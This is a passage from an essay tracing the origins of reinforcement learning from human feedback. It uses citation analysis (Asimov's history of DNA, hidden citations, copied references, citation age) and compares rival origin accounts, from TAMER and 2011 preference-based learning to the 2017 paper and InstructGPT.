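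They drew two networks from these. The first linked two discoveries if Asimov had said or implied that the later one depended on the earlier. The second linked them if a paper on the later discovery cited a paper on the earlier one, directly or through an intermediate work.

| Links between discoveries | Number |
|---|---|
| In Asimov's history, with a matching direct citation | 15 |
| In Asimov's history, with a matching indirect citation | 13 |
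| In Asimov's history only | 15 |
| In the citations only | 31 |

Citations matched 28 of Asimov's 43 links, or 65%, far more than expected by chance. If the 59 citation links had been distributed at random among the 780 possible pairs of the 40 discoveries, only about three would have matched. But the matching rule was generous, since the team looked for indirect routes wherever it found no direct citation. Direct citations alone matched only 35%.

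Asimov wrote mostly from memory, and Garfield and colleagues think that some of the 31 extra links reflect real influences he left out, while others are citations made out of politeness. The citations also led them to a 1956 paper on the structure of RNA that they thought belonged in the history. Garfield ran the company that produced the *Science Citation Index*, so the team had an interest in showing that citations were useful, though it reported the mismatches in detail.

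The papers on eleven of the discoveries cite none of the earlier ones. Asimov names no predecessor for seven of these discoveries, so they look like real starting points, but he does name one for each of the other four. The 2019 Darmstadt paper on summaries resembles those four, since it omits the 2017 paper even though three of its own authors had cited that paper a year earlier.

Citations can also connect two lines of work long after the work was done. In the 1920s, Hermann Muller studied mutations and Phoebus Levene studied the chemistry of nucleic acids, and there was no obvious reason to relate the two. In 1961, Muller cited Levene. OpenAI may have made a similar link when it credited learning to rank in 2020, since it had already been using a pairwise loss for three years.

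Both networks omit Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray work helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA. None of the 65 papers is hers. Watson and Crick's 1953 article doesn't list her work among its references, but it mentions her unpublished results in the acknowledgments. Reading the article's last paragraph would have corrected the omission, whereas adding citations to Asimov's account would not have.

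### What happens to Mendel

*Connectivity in a Citation Network* (Hummon and Doreian, 1989) introduced main path analysis, which finds the most heavily travelled chain through a literature, and applied it to Garfield's citation data. Three ways of counting produced the same path of ten events, which begins with Friedrich Miescher's isolation of nucleic acid, passes through Watson and Crick, and ends with Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei's work on the genetic code in the early 1960s. Hummon and Doreian also started a path from every other event that a later one cited, and nearly all of those paths joined the main one.

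This path is quite a good short history of the chemistry of DNA, but it leaves out Gregor Mendel. In the citation network, his laws of inheritance connect only to George Beadle and Edward Tatum's experiments on mould, published in 1941, and neither connects to anything else. No method of counting chains could have included him, because the links were missing from the data.

RLHF has a different problem because a long citation chain can lead to a component that researchers later discarded. Price and Evans recommend replacing the single main path with all the works on the longest chains. Starting from the 2017 paper, this would favour the three-hop route through *APRIL* and Joachims to Herbrich over the single hop to Bradley and Terry, even though the 2017 team used Bradley and Terry's formula rather than the ranking SVM's loss.

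### Too ordinary or too familiar to cite

In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) looked for influences in the text of articles on biogeography, the science of where plants and animals live. They found that most of what had influenced the articles went uncited. Authors cited some types of influential work and routinely left out others.

The 2017 paper shows a similar pattern. It cites sources for its software and simulated environments, but not for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from simply memorising its data, or for training several models on random resamples of the same data. Both techniques were standard by 2017, and readers would have recognised them.

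One of the missing sources matters more to the ancestry of RLHF. Researchers have known since 1992 that a learning system can choose useful questions by training several models and asking about the cases on which they disagree, a technique called "query by committee". The 2017 method does this with its three reward models, but the paper compares its rule only to Daniel and colleagues' method, which measured the uncertainty of a single model. The team may have known query by committee too well to think of citing it, or may have arrived at it independently. A reader who follows only the paper's citations will find Daniel and colleagues' work on the robot hand but miss the older and more similar technique.

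In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named the extreme form of this "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes such common knowledge that people stop citing its source. Merton considered it the highest form of recognition.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often physics papers mention a discovery without citing the work that founded it. They used machine learning on the papers' full text to find phrases that stand for a particular discovery, such as "quantum discord", and matched each phrase with the topic's founding papers. A paper that uses the phrase without citing any of them counts as a hidden citation. Across 343 topics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the figure was 8.8.

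The more papers mentioned a discovery, the smaller the share that cited its source. The number of citations the discovery already had made almost no difference. A mention without a citation is called a hidden citation. The source can often still be traced, because around 60% of hidden citations come from papers that cite another work that cites the original.

InstructGPT fits this pattern well, since it is linked to Bradley and Terry through the 2017 paper. Meng and colleagues' method would still miss it, because the method searches for a phrase and InstructGPT gives the formula without the name "Bradley–Terry". Their count must therefore miss many similar links.

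They also found that 78.8% of the founding papers don't contain, in the title or abstract, the phrase that later came to stand for the discovery, which suggests that other people usually supply it. The title and abstract of the 2017 paper don't contain "reinforcement learning from human feedback" either. So the lack of that phrase in an older paper doesn't count against it as an ancestor of RLHF.

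### Copied references

Reference lists also include some works that the citing authors never read. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how common this is. Two people are unlikely to make the same page-number error independently, so a repeated misprint suggests that one copied the reference from the other, or that both copied it from a third.

Their main example was a celebrated physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most popular one appeared 78 times. Suppose that the first person to make each mistake had looked at the original and everyone who repeated it had not. The share of readers is then

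$$R \approx \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, even if those who just checked the reference in a reliable database count as readers. Fuller models, which allow people to make new mistakes while copying references, give 22% or 17%, depending on the assumptions.

Other estimates vary widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up, describes one study that found 23% of citations were copied and another that found 86%, though the second is based on only seven papers. The 23% figure is based on the assumption that everyone who copied the reference copied it from one particular book, which would make the figure too low.

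Copying a reference is weak evidence that someone hasn't read the paper. They may have read it carefully and still taken its volume and page numbers from another list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this was rare when copying a reference took as much effort as typing it from the original. Now that people can paste complete entries from a database, a shared error is even weaker evidence that they haven't read the paper. Ryan Lowe, for example, who co-wrote InstructGPT, had also co-written one of the nine works in the list it took from the 2020 paper.

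Errors can help show where a reference came from. The 2017 paper dates Duncan Luce's 1959 book on choice to 2005, the year of a reprint. It also misspells Roger Shepard's name when it calls the rule behind its loss the "Luce-Shephard" rule. A later paper with the same date and misspelling would very probably have copied them from the 2017 paper or from something that had copied it, whether or not its authors had read the originals.

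### How far back researchers look

Even authors who read everything they cite may not look very far back. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, examined the references in about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the cited works had appeared in the five years before the paper that cited them. Works at least ten years old made up about 30% of references in 2014, but only about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the change largely to the success of deep neural networks.

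The 2017 paper, from a neighbouring field, has even more recent references. Of the 45 works, 34 (76%) appeared in 2012 or later, and only six (13%) were at least ten years old by the dates in the list. The average age is seven years, but three works on choice and chess ratings account for more than half of the combined age. Without them, the average is 3.6 years. The oldest listed work in which people train an agent with feedback is Knox and Stone's from 2009, so a reader would have to go through their papers or others to find Cobot (2001) or Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen robot (2006).

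InstructGPT goes further and cites no work that was even ten years old. By Singh's figures, about one in six references in a typical language paper of the time would have been at least that old.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, object to calling this forgetfulness. They studied about 300,000 papers in 15 fields and found the same trend across AI, where the average age of references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. In their view, these fields produce new knowledge faster, so there is more recent work to cite. *Citation Amnesia* (2024), which covers 20 fields, notes that Nguyen and Eger found no such shift in older fields such as mathematics and physics.

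Singh's figures partly support this explanation. Reference lists grew by about 42% between 2014 and 2021. If a 2014 paper had 100 references, about 30 were to older works. The equivalent 2021 paper had 142, with about 25 to older works. Even if that number had stayed at 30, the share would have fallen from 30% to 21%. Most of the fall therefore comes from adding newer references, and a smaller part from citing fewer older works.

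Which explanation is right matters little to anyone tracing a method. In a fast-moving field, the older sources are usually a few reference lists back, so a search that stops at the first or second list will make the method look newer than it is.

### Why citations still deserve weight

The main advantage of a reference list is that it is fixed at publication. The 2017 paper came out more than five years before ChatGPT, when nobody could have known how much credit there would be to share. Once a method becomes famous, people have reason to remember their own part as larger or smaller than it was, but the list stays the same. It is also public, so the people it leaves out can complain and anyone can check it against the works it cites.

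Garfield and colleagues add that another paper will usually cite what one paper omits, partly because referees can insist on missing sources. This holds fairly well for RLHF, since the earlier OpenAI papers cite the older sources that InstructGPT omits. It holds less well for Christiano's essays and for query by committee, which all of these papers could omit for the same reasons.

Hummon and Doreian admit that people also cite works to flatter, to criticise or to make a paper look more impressive, but argue that in many disciplines citation counts agree well with expert opinion of a work. That is a good defence of using citation counts to measure importance. It is less helpful for establishing descent, because an important work can receive thousands of citations from people who took nothing from it.

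### Checks on a doubtful link

A shared component is stronger evidence of a link between two papers if the inventors could easily have done something else. The KL penalty is therefore stronger evidence than the pairwise logistic loss, which several people derived independently. Accidental details, such as a repeated misspelling, can be even stronger evidence.

The wording of a citation also matters. The Heidelberg translators explicitly credit the 2017 paper for their formula, which leaves little doubt about what they borrowed and from whom. A general remark about earlier work in the area is much harder to interpret.

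Testimony is most useful for what only the participants know, such as why Christiano's team used real people. It deserves more trust if the witness spoke early, had nothing to gain, or gave details that someone can check. For example, author lists confirm who worked on OpenAI's language models, but no document cited here confirms the conversation in which Amodei argued for human feedback.

The link between the 2017 paper and Akrour's work is the hardest to judge. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge following Akrour's approach, but their wording fits two histories. The team may have read Akrour's papers and set out to extend them, or it may have started from Christiano's essays, designed the method, and recognised the resemblance while writing up the results. The paper's list of differences from Akrour's work would read the same in either case. A dated draft, an email or an interview could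 help settle the question if it showed when the team first read *APRIL*.

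## Who disputes the usual origin story, and on what grounds?

In the usual account, RLHF began with the 2017 paper. Other histories start with preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011 or with TAMER in 2008, and one goes back to a French logic textbook of 1662. These accounts mostly match on what happened and when, but differ on what counts as RLHF. Some alignment researchers also disagree about who deserves credit or blame for it.

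### Whom recent papers credit

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 give a rough idea of how common the usual account is. They returned 17 items from 2025 and 2026. Two are textbooks, and five name nobody in the matching passages, which leaves ten papers.

Two of the searches used only the method's name and returned *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), *CAMEL* (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026) and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

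The other two searches were about the method's origins and mentioned preference-based reinforcement learning, TAMER or interactive reinforcement learning, so they favoured papers that discuss the older work. They returned *RLNVR* (2025), *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025).

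The table covers only the passage in which each paper introduces RLHF, and a paper may credit other work elsewhere.

| Search | Paper | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Chen and colleagues | The 2017 paper, as the "seminal work" |
| Name only | *CAMEL* | Early preference-based reinforcement learning and its adaptation to language, citing the 2017 paper and Ziegler and colleagues |
| Name only | Liu, Shi and Sun | InstructGPT for the procedure, Bradley and Terry for the preference formula |
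| Name only | *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* | InstructGPT |
| Name only | *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* | Ziegler and colleagues for the method, Bradley and Terry for the formula |
| Origins | *RLNVR* | Christiano and colleagues, who "pioneered" it |
| Origins | *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* | The 2017 paper |
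| Origins | *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* | The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues for preferences; the 2017 paper as "classical" preference-based reinforcement learning |
| Origins | *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | The same survey and two 2012 papers, by Akrour's and Fürnkranz's groups, for preferences; Ziegler and colleagues and InstructGPT for language models |
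| Origins | *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* | TAMER, Deep TAMER and COACH, as methods that many RLHF systems incorporate |

The 2017 paper appears in five of the ten passages, but only three present it as the source of RLHF. Of the five papers found by name alone, one gives the usual account and three trace the method no further back than 2019. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* defines RLHF as a way to fine-tune large language models, so nothing much earlier could count as RLHF under that definition. Ten papers are too few to measure how common each account is, but they show that papers give different origins even when they aren't arguing about history.

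Some papers credit the 2017 paper with things it didn't do. Chen and colleagues write that it combined a reward model with PPO, but Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization for the robots. The PPO paper came out about five weeks after theirs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* cites the 2017 paper for a procedure that starts from a pretrained policy, but the 2017 paper's policies started out acting at random.

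*RLNVR* says the 2017 paper's key insight was that people are better at comparing two options than at giving absolute scores. But Christiano and colleagues claimed only that comparisons were easier "in some domains", and the two groups that founded preference-based reinforcement learning had built their methods on comparisons six years earlier. Mistakes like these suggest that some authors learned the method from later descriptions and cite the 2017 paper because it is the customary reference. If so, a hundred such citations would be little better evidence of the method's origin than ten.

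### The case for 2011

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues argue that RLHF "in its modern guise" originated in the preference-based reinforcement learning of 2011. In their view, the decisive step was to infer a system's objective from qualitative judgments, such as which of two behaviours is better, rather than from the numerical rewards that earlier systems used. Akrour's and Cheng's groups took that step independently. "RLHF" was at first just another name for preference-based reinforcement learning, according to the survey.

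The 2017 paper supports much of this. In it, Christiano and colleagues write that the basic approach of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it "has been considered previously", and they name Akrour's papers as the ones they follow.

Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the survey's four authors, also co-wrote Cheng's 2011 paper, so the survey isn't neutral. But it gives equal credit to Akrour's group, which worked separately and is the one the 2017 team acknowledges.

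A better objection comes from the survey's own inclusion criteria. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on methods that learn a reward model from people and keep running while those people answer. They say this second feature distinguishes RLHF from more direct ways of involving a person. Neither of the 2011 systems meets these criteria. Cheng's had no reward model, Akrour's robot stopped for a ranking after each attempt, and both used a program instead of a person to do the judging. The 2017 system meets all of them. So 2011 is a good date for the idea of learning behaviour from comparisons, but the survey's account of what makes RLHF practical fits 2017 much better.

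### How the name changed its meaning

Kaufmann and colleagues write that the term "RLHF" came later, as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning". They cite the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT and a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

The wording dates back to at least 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" to describe the experiments with TAMER, COACH and Pilarski's prosthetic arm, rather than their own method. About a month later, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber used nearly the same phrase for a translation system that used simulated ratings.

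At that point the phrase was just an ordinary description. The same part of the 2017 paper contains "reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings", which never became a name. Lambert recalls that in its early days people also called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences". The titles of OpenAI's papers changed from "human preferences" in 2017 and 2019 to "human feedback" in 2020 and 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues are therefore probably right about when the phrase became the name of a method, though the phrase itself appeared earlier.

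To show that the two terms were interchangeable, Kaufmann and colleagues wrongly say that the 2017 team used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning". In the preprint, that phrase appears only in the titles of three works in the reference list. The text does mention "the general problem of reinforcement learning from preferences", so the team recognised the problem but didn't use the field's name for it. Kaufmann and colleagues' mistake doesn't weaken the case for descent from the older field, because that case depends on what the 2017 team said it borrowed.

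Today "RLHF" covers much more than either phrase did in 2017, and each extension of the term changes how old the method seems. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten types of feedback. Preference-based reinforcement learning covers four, all comparisons or rankings, while RLHF covers all ten, including approval signals like those TAMER used, corrections and comments in ordinary language. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* also includes demonstrations, citing a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues exclude work based purely on demonstrations from their survey.

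Lambert notes that in casual use "RLHF" has also become a synonym for several overlapping approaches. One is direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If that counts as RLHF, so might the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues, which also learned a policy directly from comparisons.

### Is TAMER's model a reward model?

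The early history in Lambert's book begins with TAMER, as one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF, then turns to COACH and the 2017 paper. The book refers readers to a survey for other work on learning from preferences, so Akrour, Wilson and Daniel don't appear. Lambert calls the 2017 paper the "primary reference" and the work that introduced RLHF. He says only that TAMER's approach is similar, though a reader could easily conclude from this history that the 2017 method grew out of TAMER.

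The chapter is meant to be short and to focus on the work that led to ChatGPT, which explains most of its gaps. Its chronology is loose in one place, where it describes COACH as appearing at the same time as TAMER or soon after, although COACH appeared nine years later.

Lambert and Kaufmann disagree about what TAMER learns, and this affects whether it looks like an ancestor. Lambert says that it learns a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues say that it treats human feedback as samples of the "optimal action-value function", and group it with methods that learn directly from human rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best way to continue from there:

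$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The original TAMER looks only one step ahead, so $\gamma = 0$. The second term disappears, leaving $Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a)$, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

Whether a person's approval is treated as a reward or as a value matters once the system looks further ahead. The system should add up the rewards it expects in future, but a value already includes later consequences, so adding up values would count them twice. Knox and Stone used the value interpretation to justify the original TAMER and explored the reward interpretation in their 2013 paper. Both interpretations therefore have some basis in their work, but only the reward interpretation leads to training a policy on a learned reward, as RLHF does.

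*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* makes the stronger claim that many RLHF systems have incorporated TAMER and similar algorithms. That may be true of some systems for training robots, but the papers in the OpenAI line leading to InstructGPT don't credit any part of their method to TAMER.

### Human feedback in translation

Language researchers also have a claim to the origin of RLHF, although hardly anyone makes it. Chen and colleagues come closest to making it by listing machine translation among the first applications of RLHF to language, citing papers by Nguyen and Kreutzer. But they mention it after OpenAI's papers on style and summaries, and present all of this work as an application of the 2017 framework.

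The dates are consistent with a stronger claim. The Heidelberg group published its first method for learning to translate from pairwise preferences before the 2017 paper came out, and it published its system with a learned reward model more than a year before Ziegler and colleagues published theirs.

The reply is that the first of these had no reward model, and the second took its pairwise formula from Christiano and colleagues. Translation researchers can reasonably claim to have used RLHF on text before OpenAI published any such work, but their claim to have invented the method is much weaker. Even the claim about text depends on the wording, since *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) gives the 2019 paper as the initial RLHF work on large language models, and the Heidelberg group didn't use one.

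### From a logic textbook to control theory

Lambert and colleagues give the longest history, calling RLHF the "intellectual culmination" of several fields. They begin the history of its objectives with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that pleasures and pains could be measured on a common scale. Lambert and colleagues credit the philosopher Frank Ramsey with the first quantitative application of these ideas, in 1931, although Daniel Bernoulli had published a formula for the usefulness of money in 1738.

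A second strand comes from engineering, where Richard Bellman found a way in the 1950s to break a long series of decisions into single steps, so that a controller could work out the best action at each point. Psychologists who studied how animals learn contributed the word "reward". Reinforcement learning combined these ideas with learning by trial and error. In the book's version of this history, Lambert adds modern deep learning as a third strand.

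The best argument for going back this far is that RLHF inherited assumptions from these fields, which helps explain why its designers treat preferences as if they were an engineering objective. Lambert and colleagues list several of these assumptions, including that any preference can be measured as a number, that a higher reward means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. They are often reasonable in control engineering, where an engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can say exactly what success is. But people's preferences change over time and depend on the situation, and a question put to a chatbot may have no best answer.

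This account is much weaker as a claim about descent, because most of it is background to reinforcement learning as a whole and doesn't explain why anyone trained a reward model on comparisons. The 2017 paper doesn't cite Bentham, Ramsey or Bellman. Its oldest sources are a 1952 article by Bradley and Terry and a 1957 article by Shepard.

The mathematics is different too. Ramsey measured how much people value things by offering them bets. If someone is indifferent between having B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's value lies halfway between the other two:

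$$u(B) = \tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(C)$$

RLHF's formula isn't a version of Ramsey's, although both turn choices into numbers. Ramsey's method uses bets and works only if the person chooses consistently. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses, involves no bets and gets its scale from inconsistent choices, since the gap between two scores depends on how often people choose each item. If everyone always chose B over C, training on that pair would keep pushing their scores apart.

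Lambert and colleagues' timeline separates the continuous development of particular technologies from links that are only conceptual or concern motivation. They are mainly looking for hidden assumptions and the resulting risks, so their account can be right about those even if no one at OpenAI had read Ramsey.

### Did the alignment community invent it?

People who work on AI alignment argue about credit for a different reason. In his 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research, Christiano answered critics who blamed alignment researchers for the method. Oddly, this has Christiano playing down the importance of work that others say only his community would have done.

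One critic set out the case for responsibility in the comments under the essay. The critic wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The critic put the time between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, so other labs had even longer to act.

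Christiano disagreed on both points. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it talked directly to the user and was easy for the public to access, at a time when few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He thought training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought others would have developed RLHF anyway, such as John Schulman, who was already focused on reinforcement learning and whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT.

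The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that a better example would be an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's.

Such a team is hard to find. Lambert's history lists two DeepMind systems from 2022, GopherCite, which used RLHF to support answers with citations, and Sparrow, which used it to hold conversations. Both were built before ChatGPT came out, so the critic was wrong to say that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI. But Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, co-wrote both papers, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. The university groups in Heidelberg and Darmstadt were further removed from OpenAI, but both knew the 2017 paper.

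It is also a poor test of what would have happened without the alignment researchers. Once a method is published, other labs can copy it instead of reinventing it, so nearly everyone who uses it will have some connection to the people who published it. Work from before the 2017 paper, or from too soon afterwards to have started in response to it, is better evidence. Kreutzer and colleagues' 2017 translation method is one example. *Deep TAMER* may be another, since it combined human feedback with deep networks only three months after the 2017 paper, although its authors had read that paper by the time they published. One reviewer of the 2017 paper considered its method a trivial extension of existing ones.

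Together these make it likely that someone else would have combined deep reinforcement learning with human judgments within a few years. They are weaker evidence of when someone would have applied the method to a large language model, which required access to such models, a team willing to continue after the first prototype looked unpromising, and a budget for tens of thousands of human judgments.

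The argument about ChatGPT is harder to settle. Christiano cited comparisons that had found real but modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and the other by RLHF. The critic later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released for its Bing search engine in February 2023. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and the critic thought its behaviour made it unfit to be a product. Another commenter added that tests on ordinary tasks may miss how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. That is a reasonable objection to the comparisons Christiano cited, but the Sydney example depends on the observer's guess, and Sydney and ChatGPT also differed in other ways.

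*Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, makes a milder claim for the alignment community. It says that preferences became the core of RLHF as that community looked for ways to optimise for complicated objectives such as "human values". This fits the motives that OpenAI's researchers gave, but it doesn't explain where learning from preferences originated, since Akrour's and Fürnkranz's groups had taken it up for other purposes.

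Lambert and colleagues trace the language-model branch of RLHF to another alignment work, a 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues to align AI systems using learned reward models. The proposal may have influenced how people thought about the method, but it can't have started the work on language, because Christiano and Alec Radford had built a prototype in mid-2017.

The academic account also gives alignment research a role in RLHF's origins. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as a category that includes both preference-based reinforcement learning and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and they credit the second to Christiano. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning originally used absolute scores, so it contributed the idea of saving human effort, while the use of comparisons came from the older field of preference-based reinforcement learning.

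### What "origin" can mean

Much of the dispute goes away when each account has to say which kind of beginning it means.

| Meaning of "origin" | Earliest good candidate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| First model of a person's approval | TAMER (2008) | It trained no separate policy |
| First idea of scoring behaviour by comparisons and improving the policy on that score | Akrour and colleagues (2011) | A program made the comparisons |
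| First working system with real people, a learned reward and a policy trained on it | Knox and Stone (2013) | It learned from approval signals and worked only on a small grid |
| First at scale | The 2017 paper | It had nothing to do with language |
| First for text | Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) | Most of the reward models' training data had automatic scores |
| First with a large pretrained language model | Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Its summarising models mostly learned to copy |
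| First widely used product | InstructGPT (2022) | Most of its method was two or more years old |
| First use as the name of a method | Askell and colleagues (2021) | The phrase was already in use as a description in 2017 |

On these terms, Kaufmann's date of 2011, Lambert's mention of TAMER and the usual citation of the 2017 paper can all be correct. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* can also be right to cite the 2019 paper, because it discusses only language models. Even the claim that Knox "pioneered" RLHF is correct if it means that Knox built an early working system, but not if it means that OpenAI got the method from TAMER.

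Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. It is still unclear whether the 2017 team started from Akrour's papers, which affects how much credit for the idea belongs to preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and his critic would also still disagree about how much later RLHF would have arrived without alignment researchers. Their other disagreement, about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, is the easiest to test. OpenAI could take the model behind the original ChatGPT, train one version on good conversations alone and another with RLHF as well, and let the public use both.
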